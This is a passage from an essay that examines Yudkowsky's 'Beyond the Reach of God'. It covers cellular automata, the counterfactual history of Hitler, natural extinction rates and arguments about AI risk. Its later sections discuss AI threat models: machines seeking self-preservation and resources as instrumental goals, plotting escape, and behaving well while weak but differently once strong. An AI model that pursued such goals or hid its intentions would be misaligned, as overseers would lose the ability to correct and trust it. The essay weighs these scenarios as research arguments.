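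In support, the commenter quoted John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence. In *Simplest universal Turing machine*, McCarthy (2007) recalled hoping in the 1950s that the smallest machine able to run any computation would reveal something about the nature of computation, but it did not. As people found simpler machines, the methods for entering information grew more elaborate, and so did the proofs that the machines could run any computation. The proof for the latest and smallest machine reportedly ran to 44 pages.

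McCarthy was responding to a prize that the scientist Stephen Wolfram had offered for that proof. Two days later Wolfram (2007), in *Simple Turing Machines, Universality, Encodings, etc*, defended the search for small machines. He wrote that experiments with simple programs disprove the common assumption that a system with simple rules must behave simply. Wolfram thought such machines more informative than McCarthy did, but his point also supports vilhelm s. If simple rules can produce behaviour that nobody would guess from reading them, reading them is a poor way to find out what they exclude.

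The fact that no rule forbids torture does not, by itself, show that torture can happen. Mathematicians have proved that some patterns in the Game of Life, called Gardens of Eden, can appear only at the very beginning, because no earlier state leads to them. No single rule forbids these patterns, but the rules together make it impossible for them to develop.

The commenter Vilhelm s suggested two possible forms for a hidden rule of fairness, though he found neither very plausible. One was that nobody can build conscious beings in a universe whose higher-level rules don't enforce fairness. The other was that no conscious tyrant can help feeling some gloom about what he has done. Another commenter replied that any such constraint would be a property of the patterns and not of whatever they run on. In the real world, that would make it a property of people and societies, and would rule out "a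 lot of religion and magical thinking".

This reply concedes that fairness could emerge, but it changes what a person would have to show. Life can run any computation, so it contains a cheerful tyrant if any computation amounts to one. A Garden of Eden excludes only one arrangement of cells, and the same computation can run on countless others. To exclude cheerful tyrants, something about minds would have to make them impossible on every kind of machine. Until 2002 Yudkowsky himself believed something close to this about superintelligent machines. The idea isn't contradictory, but it is a bold claim about psychology that needs evidence about minds. Even if it were true, it would protect only against harm that minds do on purpose, and not against a virus, for example.

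One commenter tried to dismiss the possibility more quickly, with the rule of thumb that you can simulate whatever you can imagine, since your brain is itself a simulator. That rule is unreliable, because people can imagine finding the largest prime number, as long as they don't look too closely, and there isn't one. A later commenter called deeb argued the opposite, that words alone rarely reveal whether an idea contradicts itself, so nobody can know what moral order a simulated world would have until they have run the simulation. Deeb was right about the limits of imagination, but that uncertainty is no reason to expect a moral order.

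### Justice after death

An atheist reader accepted that terrible and unfair things happen on Earth but pointed out that Yudkowsky had not ruled out something making up for them later. "Souls are the loophole", the reader wrote, because God could leave every cell in the program alone and still take the victims' souls to heaven. Another commenter supposed that God could switch off a simulated being's feelings without changing what the program does. Someone else said that more parents might let a toddler be hit by a car if they could repair the child afterwards.

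The objection works as a defence of belief in God. Yudkowsky's God has to intervene in events because the thought experiment gives him no other way to be good. If there is an afterlife, a just God could leave cruelty unpunished in this world, so we can't use that cruelty to tell which of the two universes we live in. The reader who raised the objection rejected the afterlife on other grounds, as an unnecessary assumption.

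But an afterlife doesn't protect anything on Earth. If God collects the souls and leaves the cells alone, every later state of the grid is the same as it would have been without him. Someone who trusts in heaven can be sure that no mind is permanently lost, which to many believers is the guarantee that matters most, but not that humanity will still exist in a thousand years. In planning for the world's future, they are in the same position as an atheist.

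### Which universe is this one?

A summary at the head of the 2012 thread *[SEQ RERUN] Beyond the Reach of God* ends with the question of which of the two universes looks more like our own. The thought experiment cannot settle that question of fact. It shows only that a lawful world without a protector makes sense, so anyone who calls such a world unthinkable is mistaken.

A protected universe is just as easy to describe mathematically. One could add a rule to Life that keeps the grid as it is whenever the next step would leave it empty. Two adjacent cells would then last forever, and diehard would stop one step before it vanished and stay there. Extinction would be impossible even though no God watched over the cells, and each step would still follow from the one before it. We can therefore imagine both kinds of universe equally well, so we need some other way to decide between them.

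Applying the ordinary rules to a cell requires checking only eight others, but applying the extra rule requires checking the entire grid. The laws that physicists have found resemble the ordinary rules, because they relate what happens in one place to conditions close by, using quantities such as mass and electric charge. A law that kept humanity alive would be more like the extra rule. It would need to include something like a definition of a human being and a count of how many were left. Physicists have found no such law, and their predictions succeed without one. For example, the load at which a cable will break can be predicted without knowing whether it is holding up gravel or children.

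This is good evidence for neutrality in ordinary events, and it supports Yudkowsky's conclusion better than the Game of Life does. It is weaker evidence against a protector who acts only in the most extreme cases, because laboratories do not test those, so the evidence about them has to come from history. If God has a limit on what he will allow, it must lie beyond everything that has already happened, so every atrocity rules out some limit that a believer might have hoped for. But no atrocity so far can rule out a limit set just short of human extinction.

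Humanity's survival so far does little to support such a limit, though. Anyone looking back would see a history that their species had survived, whether or not anything protected it.

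## The essay's historical cases, and the extinctions it does not cite

Yudkowsky draws on three pieces of history in *Beyond the Reach of God*, none of them an extinction. Genghis Khan is an example of cruelty that goes unpunished. Adolf Hitler's conception illustrates contingency, meaning that a large event can depend on small causes that could easily have been otherwise. The American journalist William Shirer, who was shocked by the full extent of Nazi crimes, is an example of someone who had assumed there was a limit to such crimes.

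### Genghis Khan

Yudkowsky's Khan lives in the essay's what-if universe, so what the essay says about him is true by stipulation. The evidence comes from the real Genghis Khan, who died in 1227, in his sixties and still at war. The Mongol conquests killed millions of people, but he was never tried or overthrown, and his sons inherited an empire that kept growing. Nobody knows whether he was happier than most people, as Yudkowsky's Khan is, but the argument doesn't require it. His career is enough to refute the idea that extreme cruelty is always punished within the criminal's lifetime.

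The Mongol advance stopped for ordinary reasons. Most of their troops went home after the death of a later Great Khan, and in 1260 an Egyptian army beat the rest at Ain Jalut in Palestine. The people further west were lucky that time, which can also happen in a neutral universe.

### One hour in 1888

Hitler was born in April 1889, so his parents conceived him in the summer of 1888. Yudkowsky asks whether the twentieth century would have gone differently if they had had sex an hour earlier. They would almost certainly have had a different child, because each of the millions of sperm carries a different selection of the father's genes. That child would have had about an even chance of being a girl, and the Nazi party did not let women lead it.

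Many would say that someone else would have taken Hitler's place and that the Second World War would have happened in much the same way, but Yudkowsky calls this an "unreasonable belief". He concludes from his reading that Hitler's personality drove most of the events, often against the advice of his generals. He knows of no empirical reason to doubt this, and suspects that people doubt it mainly because they cannot accept that something so terrible could happen for so little reason.

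A commenter replied with evidence that another great war was likely with or without Hitler. In 1919, when Hitler was still unknown, the economist John Maynard Keynes warned that the Treaty of Versailles, which ended the First World War with Germany, was driving people into conditions where they would listen to any promise of hope or revenge. The commenter compared Europe to a dry forest, where one spark matters little because another will soon fall. After 1945 the Marshall Plan roughly followed Keynes's 1919 advice, and no great European war came after it.

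The commenter thought Europe was like a forest where many sparks were about equally likely to start a fire, while Yudkowsky thought it was like one where a single spark accounted for most of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that ten sparks each have a 20 per cent chance of starting a fire. The chance of a fire is 89 per cent, and removing one spark lowers it only to 87 per cent. If instead nine sparks have a 2 per cent chance each and the tenth has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of a fire is 83 per cent, but removing the tenth spark lowers it to 17 per cent.

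Yudkowsky probably wrote the reply under the comment, since another reader answered it by reminding its writer how often he had called the universe deterministic. The writer denied claiming that Germany would have been perfectly fine without Hitler. His claim was that the century would have gone substantially differently, and that the war "might not have happened". A later commenter listed the Dreyfus affair, Mussolini, Franco and the crash of 1929 as signs that fascism had deep roots across Europe. The commenter agreed that events would have differed without Hitler but thought it very unlikely that his absence alone would have prevented the war.

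By this point the two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. Both expected history to have gone differently and accepted that Germany might still have fought somebody. They still differed on how likely another great war was, and perhaps on how closely it would have to resemble the real one to count as the same war.

### Hitler's part in the war

Richard Evans, a British historian of Nazi Germany, partly supports each view in an interview with Laurence Rees. He calls Hitler's beliefs "absolutely paramount" as a cause of the war. Hitler was already telling people privately in 1932 and 1933 that he would have a general war. He wanted to fight in September 1938 and felt cheated when the Munich Agreement gave him part of Czechoslovakia without a war. Some senior officers thought Germany so unprepared that they considered removing him that year. This fits Yudkowsky's picture of a man overriding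 his generals. But Evans also says that much of the military elite wanted another war to regain what Germany had lost in the first, and that even without Hitler, war might well have come later in the 1940s.

Ian Kershaw, a biographer of Hitler, writes in *The Challenge of Confronting Hitler's Moral Stain on Europe* that it would be absurd to reduce the war and the Holocaust to one man's actions, and equally absurd to deny that Hitler was central to them. He calls Hitler the "chief author" of both, but his biography gives more weight to social structure than that phrase suggests. According to The Nation's *Why It Happened the Way It Did*, Kershaw's Hitler is at first almost a blank space onto which powerful groups of Germans project their own ambitions. He takes a decisive part in policy, above all on the war, only later, when he has come to believe the myth that others made for him.

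If that is right, another man might have taken Hitler's place in 1933, but it is much less clear that he would have chosen the same war in 1939. Even Hitler's rise to office was not inevitable. Henry Turner's *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power* (1996) attributes his appointment in January 1933 largely to the schemes and misjudgements of a few men around the president.

Keynes's warning is also weaker evidence than the commenter supposed. Keynes resigned from the British delegation on 5 June 1919, three weeks before the Treaty of Versailles was signed, according to Emre's essay *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*. That summer he wrote the book of the same name, which argued that Germany could not afford the reparations. The French economist Étienne Mantoux replied in *The Carthaginian Peace* (1946) that Hitler's Germany set aside even larger sums each year to prepare for war. This answers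 Keynes on what Germany could pay, but people can resent a payment they can afford. Hitler used a crude version of Keynes's story to justify his invasions, according to an essay in Public Books, so the belief that the treaty was monstrous could do damage whether or not it was true.

The historian Margaret MacMillan (2019) agrees that the treaty mattered but asks what everyone else was doing for the twenty years between 1919 and 1939. Different decisions by many people in that time could have led to a different outcome, which makes the war look less inevitable without making it depend on Hitler alone. The long peace after 1945 is not a clean test of Keynes's advice, because the victors also occupied and divided Germany, and both sides in the Cold War soon had nuclear weapons.

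Hitler mattered least to the war in Asia and most to the Holocaust. Japan would probably have invaded China in 1937 without him, according to The National Interest's *Kill the Fuhrer*, although the American oil embargo that preceded Pearl Harbor followed a Japanese move into French Indochina, which was unlikely unless Germany had first defeated France. The historian Gavriel Rosenfeld (2013), in *No Hitler, No Holocaust (again)*, calls the view in his title the prevailing one. A commenter under the essay thought a replacement leader might well have also favored ethnic cleansing, since such hatred was common. That may be so, but a leader can persecute a people without trying to murder all of them. Kershaw told Rees, in *Hitler and the Holocaust*, that at the start nobody knew how the regime would destroy the power of the Jews, "not even Hitler", and that its policies grew more extreme after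 the invasion of Poland put two and a half million more Jews under its control.

Yudkowsky was therefore right that the war would not have happened in much the same way without Hitler, and he would have had even more support if he had chosen the Holocaust as his example. Germany might well have fought another war later, as Evans thinks, but Yudkowsky's claim allows for that. His starting point makes the case harder to prove than it needs to be. *Altered Pasts*, a Times Higher Education review of Evans's book on what-if history, warns against following an imagined change too far into the future. An hour's difference in 1888 leaves half a century for everything else to change, whereas a coup in 1938 would have removed Hitler a year before the war.

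### Whether the argument needs Hitler

The commenter who cited Keynes accepted the essay's general argument and offered a better example. The commenter suggested that without Napoleon, the French Revolution might have settled into a republic run by a few rich families, with little foreign conquest and no wars comparable to the long ones that followed. No military strongman took over after France's 1830 revolution, which is some evidence that 1799 could have ended differently. The commenter reckoned that, in proportion to the population of the time, Napoleon's wars killed about as many people as Hitler's, or more.

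Yudkowsky could drop the Hitler example and keep his main claim. If the dry-forest account is right, a war that killed tens of millions of people was likely whoever led Germany. Nothing protected the victims on that account either, and the danger was harder to remove because it didn't depend on one man.

The example was meant to undermine a different belief, that big effects need big causes. That belief matters to Yudkowsky because anyone who holds it will find it hard to feel that their own small mistake could ruin the world. But a neutral universe can contain many events that small causes don't affect. In the same thread, a reader gave the case of a hungry person who will accept a tasty hamburger however the molecules in the room move. Likewise, if a government prints much more money, prices will rise. Physical law doesn't require history to be fragile or sturdy, so people have to find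 out which it is in each case, as the historians of 1939 have tried to do.

Contingency also does not make the future look worse on balance. One commenter thought that without Hitler, General Erich Ludendorff would have led Germany and done even more harm. Another had seen it argued that Hitler damaged Germany's defence so badly that it might have won the war without him. Whether or not they were right, small causes can prevent disasters as well as bring them about, and prevented disasters leave little trace in history books.

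### Shirer and the people who could not believe it

Shirer had reported from Nazi Berlin before he wrote *The Rise and Fall of the Third Reich* (1960). Yudkowsky recalls reading in it that Shirer and others were disbelieving when they learned how much the Nazis had done. Yudkowsky was horrified too, but not disbelieving, because he already knew "there wasn't a single protection against it".

The best-known evidence about people's expectations comes from 1943, when the Polish courier Jan Karski told Felix Frankfurter, a justice of the US Supreme Court, what he had seen of the murder of Polish Jews. Frankfurter replied that he was not calling Karski a liar, but that he was unable to believe him. His reaction is very close to the feeling Yudkowsky describes, that certain things are not allowed.

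Others had better reasons for doubt. During the First World War, Allied newspapers had printed lurid stories of German atrocities, including one about a factory that boiled down corpses for fat, and some of these stories turned out to be false. Someone who remembered them might distrust similar reports in 1942 without assuming any limit on what people can do. We can't tell the two kinds of doubter apart by their disbelief alone, but it would help to know what evidence they asked for and whether they changed their minds when it came.

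Yudkowsky's calm proves little, because he was reading decades later and knew the outcome. History News Network's *Ian Kershaw*, a profile of the historian, makes the general point that events that look predictable now rarely did at the time. A fairer test of Yudkowsky's attitude would be whether it helps people take seriously a horror that has not happened yet.

The death camps refute the belief that some law or plan forbids such atrocities, but they don't show how often to expect them. Yudkowsky picked his cases because they were terrible. To estimate a rate, he would also have had to count the conquerors who failed and the crises that passed. Humanity survived both the Mongols and the Nazis, so neither case rules out a law or plan that prevents extinction.

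### Species that did not survive

The essay cites no extinct species, and it mentions human extinction only as something Yudkowsky once believed was "not allowed". The omission is surprising because the fossil record is more direct evidence against that belief than the crimes of any tyrant. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) notes that more than 99 per cent of all species that have ever existed are extinct. Some died out as their surroundings slowly changed or competitors displaced them, and others died in mass extinctions after asteroid impacts or enormous volcanic eruptions. No one intended these extinctions, so they illustrate the universe's neutrality better than Genghis Khan's killings do.

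Several other human species have also gone extinct. They are evidence against the reply that trilobites and dinosaurs don't count because the limit protects only beings with minds like ours. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000, both far longer than our own species has so far. The Neanderthals, who made tools and used fire, disappeared about 40,000 years ago, though some of their genes survive in people alive today. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our own lineage probably drove some of these species to extinction. Nothing in the record suggests a rule that protects *Homo sapiens* alone, though one could exist.

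The 99 per cent figure doesn't show how long species last. Researchers have often assumed that, before humans interfered, about one species in a million died out each year. At that rate, a given species has a one in 10,000 chance of dying out in any century, but almost all species still disappear over hundreds of millions of years. *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015) argues that the natural rate was substantially lower.

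Humans also live almost everywhere, eat almost anything and can work out what is killing them, advantages that most species lack. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. If a disaster killed 99.99 per cent of 8 billion people, 800,000 would remain. It might still be an existential catastrophe if they never recovered, but it would not by itself be an extinction.

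### A ceiling on natural risk

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the length of time humans have already survived to estimate how high the risk of human extinction from natural causes could be. That length of time reflects every natural hazard, known or unknown, whereas adding up the risks from a list of known hazards might have missed some.

They assume that the risk of extinction is the same every year and call it μ. The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−μt), where e is about 2.718. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were one in 10,000, the chance of lasting that long would be e^(−20), or about one in 500 million, so a risk that high is very hard to believe.

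"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" sets a ceiling on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes by calculating which rates would have made humanity's survival so far unlikely. At a yearly risk of one in 87,000, humanity would have had a one in ten chance of surviving 200,000 years. At one in 14,000, the chance would have been one in a million. The ceiling is lower if humanity is assumed to be older than 200,000 years.

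| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of surviving so long | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

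A yearly risk of one in 87,000 is roughly one in 870 per century. These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower. The last row is the least reliable because it treats the survival of the whole genus as the survival of one species, although several species in the genus died out.

Other evidence is consistent with the ceiling of one in 87,000 per year. The highest mammal extinction rate that the three researchers cite is 1.8 per million species per year, or about one in 560,000 per year for a single species. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once in six million years. One estimate puts very large volcanic eruptions at about one every 17,000 years, which would exceed the ceiling if each one killed everybody, but humans have lived through such eruptions. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and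 communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

### Looking back as a survivor

No species can look back on its own extinction. If a thousand intelligent species arose on different planets and 999 died out early, the scientists of the last one would still find an unbroken record of survival and might mistake their luck for safety. This survivorship bias could make the ceiling on extinction risk too low.

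Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much difference this bias makes. They supposed that a species must take some further step, such as developing language or science, before it can study its own past, and they tried four assumptions about how long that takes. In the simplest, the step can happen by chance at any time. If it takes a million years on average but species typically die out after a thousand, nearly all of the few species that take it will do so very early, and they will look back on a history of about a thousand years. Humans look back on at least 200,000 years, so a risk that high remains very unlikely even after allowing for the bias. Under this assumption, the bias never raises the upper limit on the risk by more than a factor of two.

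The result is different if science cannot appear early. Suppose every species needs exactly 195,000 years to develop it. Any species that can ask the question must then have survived that long, and only the last 5,000 years of our record would count as evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timetable implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, but such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the pace of development clearly varied. A shorter minimum would change the result less. If science needed at least 100,000 years, half the record would still count, and by the same formula the ceiling would rise only from one in 87,000 to about one in 43,000.

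The long record is therefore good evidence that natural risk is low, but poor evidence that survival is guaranteed, because at such low risk humanity would probably have survived this long without a guarantee. If human extinction were impossible, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be 100 per cent. With no protection and a yearly extinction risk of one in a million, it would still be 82 per cent.

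### Dangers with a short record

The ceiling covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. It doesn't apply to nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, which earlier humans never faced. Natural dangers can also change. For example, a new disease can now spread by plane. Anyone who thinks natural disease has more than a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe that modern conditions have made the risk at least 14 times higher than it was, or 870 times higher on the most optimistic ceiling.

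Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that human-made risks are greater than natural ones, though they admit that this is far more speculative. They cite John F. Kennedy's guess that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, which is also a guess, Kennedy's lower figure gives a one in 3,000 chance of extinction in that year alone, more than four times the paper's most cautious upper limit on natural risk.

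The survival record is little help in estimating the risk of extinction from technology. Humans have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and the formula that gave one in 87,000 for natural risks gives a ceiling of about one in 35 a year for that risk. For a technology that nobody has built yet, there are no years of survival to count, so the formula sets no ceiling.

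## From "not ruled out" to a worry about AI, 2008 to 2014

In the comments on *Beyond the Reach of God*, Hanson wanted arguments that particular disasters are likely, while Yudkowsky was thinking of people no argument could persuade. A simple model distinguishes the two problems.

Let g be a person's confidence that something guarantees humanity's survival, and let q be the risk of catastrophe if nothing does. A guarantee makes the risk zero, so the total risk is (1 − g) × q. Someone who puts q at 10 per cent should put the total risk at 1 per cent if they are 90 per cent sure of a guarantee, and at 10 per cent if they are sure there is none. Nobody has measured g or q, and the figures in the table are only illustrations.

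| Confidence in a guarantee (g) | Total risk if q is 0.1% | Total risk if q is 10% | Total risk if q is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 1% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Yudkowsky was worried about people who are 99 per cent sure of a guarantee. Even an argument that raises q from 0.1 to 90 per cent leaves their total estimate below 1 per cent, so they can hear the whole case for a danger and go on much as before. Hanson apparently had no such confidence, so his estimate depended on q. The essay argues for a lower g but doesn't settle q, so it can multiply the estimate of a reader who was sure of a guarantee by ten or a hundred without changing the estimate of a reader who never believed in one.

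The model is too simple in one respect. Yudkowsky described his old optimism as a feeling he never put into words, and such a feeling probably affects q as well, because a person who expects a happy ending may pick a low figure for the risk without looking into it. Giving up that expectation would then be a reason to re-estimate q, though it wouldn't show whether the new estimate should be higher or lower.

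Experience might make a high g reasonable. In *Severian of Nessus, Amateur Bayesian*, Farrell (2014) quotes a puzzle from the economist Noah Smith about a man who thinks God may be keeping him alive for a special purpose. Each time he survives a threat, he should believe this more, according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If he starts at 1 per cent and survives ten threats, each of which would kill an unprotected man half the time, he should end up 91 per cent sure that God is protecting him.

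The result depends on his considering only two explanations. Suppose he also starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that the threats were never dangerous. After the same ten escapes, he should be 90 per cent sure of that and only 9 per cent sure of God. Surviving a series of scares supports "we are protected" and "the scares were exaggerated" equally, so whichever seemed more likely at the start still should. People who remember many false alarms about technology have some reason to lower q for the next one, but hardly any reason to believe in a guarantee.

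### Risk over a long time

The commenter who thought annihilation certain in infinite time was right if the yearly risk stays constant, though it could take a long time. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years (0.999 to the power of 1,000) and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

But suppose the risk is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. The chance of surviving three years is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16, which is 5/8. The chance of surviving n years is (n + 2) / (2n + 2), which falls towards one half but never below it. So there is a 50 per cent chance of surviving for ever, even though every year carries some risk.

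The chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the yearly risks have a finite sum and no single year's risk is 100 per cent. The series 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on adds up to about 0.64, so it meets the condition. Risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The chance of surviving n years is then 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero. A second commenter, correcting the first, said that survival is possible if the risk is always less than 1/n. That isn't enough, because risks half that size still have an infinite sum.

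A third commenter objected that some dangers never go away, such as a collapse of the vacuum of space into a different state, which some physicists think possible. Any fixed minimum risk does make the sum of the yearly risks infinite. But a minimum of one in a billion a year would leave a 99.9 per cent chance of lasting a million years, so a risk that small has little bearing on what anyone should do about AI.

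Uncertainty about the size of a risk matters more for practical forecasts. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people who take experts' estimate of about 1 per cent for nuclear war in the next year and conclude that war within a century is more likely than not. They assume that the risk is 1 per cent every year, whatever happened in the years before, which does come to 63 per cent over a century. But a person might say 1 per cent because they are 90 per cent sure there is no danger and 10 per cent sure that the danger is 10 per cent a year. Their figure for the century should be only 10 per cent, because if the first year passes safely, the rest probably will too. Two people who both say 1 per cent for next year can therefore give very different figures for the century, depending on how much of their 1 per cent comes from doubt about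 whether the danger is real.

### Four kinds of confidence about AI

People who are optimistic about AI by default commonly believe one of four things: that a smarter machine will be kinder, that technology has always paid off, that society will react in time, or that people will survive the first failures. In a neutral universe, none of these beliefs is guaranteed to be true, though each could still be true and have evidence behind it.

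The young Yudkowsky believed that smarter minds would be kinder. In a neutral universe, the wrongness of killing everyone would not stop a machine, just as it does not stop a virus. His belief therefore depends on the factual claim that machines become more concerned for others as they become more capable. Clever people who are also kind are weak evidence for this, because people inherit a capacity for sympathy and shame whether or not they are clever, and a machine might not have that capacity. It would be better evidence if AI systems of many designs became more considerate as they became more capable, and stayed considerate when it put them at a disadvantage and they had no reason to think anyone was watching.

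The assumption that AI will be selfish needs evidence too. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about AI on their shared blog in November and December 2008. In one exchange, Hanson asked why anyone should assume that AIs without a specially friendly design would be "really genuinely selfish". The universe's neutrality gives no more reason to expect a selfish machine than a kind one, so it doesn't answer his question.

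People who trust technology because of its record have some evidence on their side. By a rough rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has not happened in n trials, its chance of happening on the next is about 1 in n + 2. If someone counts a hundred major technologies, none of which ended humanity, the rule gives the next one about a 1 in 102 chance of doing so. That chance is low, but it is alarmingly high when everyone's life is at stake. The rule also assumes that the next technology resembles the earlier ones.

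Yudkowsky thinks the record of earlier technologies does not cover AI. *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, points out that other technologies don't think for themselves, plot ways to escape or build still more powerful technology. It adds that he and Soares have similar worries about very few other things. So a person can admire what vaccines and electricity have done and still doubt that AI will follow the same pattern. To apply that record to AI, someone would have to show that even very capable systems remain tools, in the sense that they cannot work against the people who run them.

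People who expect society to react in time can also cite successes. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, two years after scientists reported a hole over Antarctica. But nothing in chemistry ensured that the warning would come before the catastrophe. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen later pointed out that if industry had happened to use bromine compounds instead of chlorine ones, the damage would have been catastrophic in the 1970s, before anyone was ready for it.

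Hanson shares this confidence without relying on a guarantee. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most problems are best left until they appear in a substantial form, because people who save their resources will have more to work with later. He allows for exceptions and asks for arguments that AI is one. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his later prediction that the change to an economy run by AI will take roughly a decade, which he thinks is "plenty of time" for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal problems. He bases the decade on the pace of earlier economic transitions. The reply questions this inference by comparing it to predicting what a single 100-megaton bomb would do to New York, where physics would be a better guide than the trend in past air raids.

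Evidence of gradual progress would support Hanson here, as would cases of companies or governments stopping a profitable project because of a warning. In 2008 he told Yudkowsky that if an AI took two years to become overwhelmingly powerful and people noticed it after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

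The hope that people will survive the first failures comes from engineering. Builders of boilers, bridges and aircraft learned a good deal from the ones that failed, and enough people were left each time to apply the lessons. In a neutral universe, a mistake can also leave nobody to learn from it. Whether AI could lead to such a mistake depends on how powerful the first badly flawed systems are, and on whether faults in strong systems show up earlier in weaker ones. Hanson proposed treating AI developers like owners of pit bulls, who should be allowed to keep their dogs only if they can pay for the injuries the dogs might cause. Insurers would then insist on tests and slow development where the results were bad. Yudkowsky thought that testing could not establish an AI's goals, because an AI might change as it rewrote itself, and good behaviour while it was weak would be little evidence of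 how it would behave once it was strong.

### The premises that make AI a likely danger

Someone who has given up all four guarantees still doesn't know how large q is. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing on machine ethics, argue that if a self-improving AI became too powerful for humans to stop, and its goals differed from human goals, the result could be disastrous. Supporting that "could" takes little more than Yudkowsky's essay already provides. To claim that the result probably would be disastrous, a writer also has to show that the goals are likely to differ, that the difference is likely to matter, and that people are unlikely to correct the problem in time.

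The orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, bears on whether a machine's goals will differ from ours. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defended it in 2012, and again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A machine with great skill of this kind could use it to cure diseases or to count grains of sand. The thesis can therefore hold even if there are moral truths that would move any fully reasonable being, because a machine might plan superbly without being fully reasonable.

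Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. It removes the guarantee that smarter machines will be kinder, much as Yudkowsky's essay removes the guarantee of providence. In the model, this lowers g without changing q. The thesis implies that designers shouldn't expect good goals to appear by themselves, but also that a very intelligent machine could have excellent goals. Bostrom therefore needed a further argument to show that AI could be dangerous. He reasoned that machines with very different final goals would share intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, because these help with almost anything. A machine whose goal is to count grains of sand would not be hostile to people, but it might seek the materials and energy they live on.

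In *Value is Fragile*, published in January 2009, Yudkowsky argued that a future not shaped by goals with "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morality would contain almost nothing of worth. He said this claim relied on more of his earlier posts than any other. On this view, known as the fragility of value, an AI is dangerous even if its goals are close to human values. One of his examples is an AI that learns nearly everything people care about except their dislike of repetition. It might find the single best experience and repeat it until the end of time.

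How much value a small error destroys depends on how the parts of a good life combine. Suppose there are ten parts, and an AI provides nine perfectly and leaves out the tenth. Nine tenths of the value remains if the parts add, but none remains if they multiply, because the missing part counts as zero. Yudkowsky thinks at least some values multiply. The boredom example makes this plausible for one of them, but many people would say that endlessly repeated happiness, though a poor future, is still better than an empty universe. If they are right, a small error might destroy much of the future's value but not all of it.

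Yudkowsky expected some readers to call this parochial and ask why a galaxy full of alien creatures, happy with their own goals, wouldn't be as good as one full of people. He replied that he had no objection to a strange civilization. He feared that a future that inherited nothing from human values would have no interesting culture at all, and might be a galaxy of paperclips with nobody there to enjoy them.

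Fragility raises q if people have to write the goals down, because a list of everything that matters will almost certainly leave something out. The effect is much smaller if a machine can learn the details from people. Yudkowsky had already rejected the written list. In the debate with Hanson, he insisted that good programmers would not load an AI with "a bag of things" they approved of, such as libertarianism or making people happy. They would have it work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. He thought this would be extremely hard. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how well machines can learn values, which people could only guess at in 2009.

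The remaining premise comes from *Beyond the Reach of God* itself and concerns uncalibrated challenges, which are problems whose difficulty nobody has matched to the abilities of the people who face them. Exams are different, because teachers set them so that pupils have some chance of passing. Yudkowsky's example of an uncalibrated challenge is a twelfth-century peasant facing death, who could do nothing to escape it and would have gained nothing by understanding the situation. Yudkowsky calls such a problem "not calibrated to your skills", and he thinks that building a safe superintelligence may be another.

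A challenge that nobody has matched to our abilities may still turn out to be easy, and the universe's neutrality gives no reason to expect one that is too hard for us. The comparison with the peasant shows that some lethal problems have been hopeless for the people of their time, but it doesn't show that AI is one of them. Judging how hard the AI problem is requires looking at the work involved. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, helps with this by contrasting two kinds of activity. Modern flying usually succeeds, after decades of engineering and checklists, and a crash often takes several separate failures at once. A new kind of computer program usually fails the first few times its writer runs it.

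A high failure rate does little harm if people can try again. Suppose each attempt at a new program has a 20 per cent chance of working. With ten attempts, the chance that at least one works is 89 per cent. People have learned most of what they do well through repeated attempts. If building a superintelligence resembles writing a new program, and the first serious failure is also the last, q is high. If it resembles flying an airliner, or if people get several attempts, q may be quite low. That made the speed and suddenness of AI's growth the most important question between Yudkowsky and his best critic.

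### Hanson's case against a sudden takeoff

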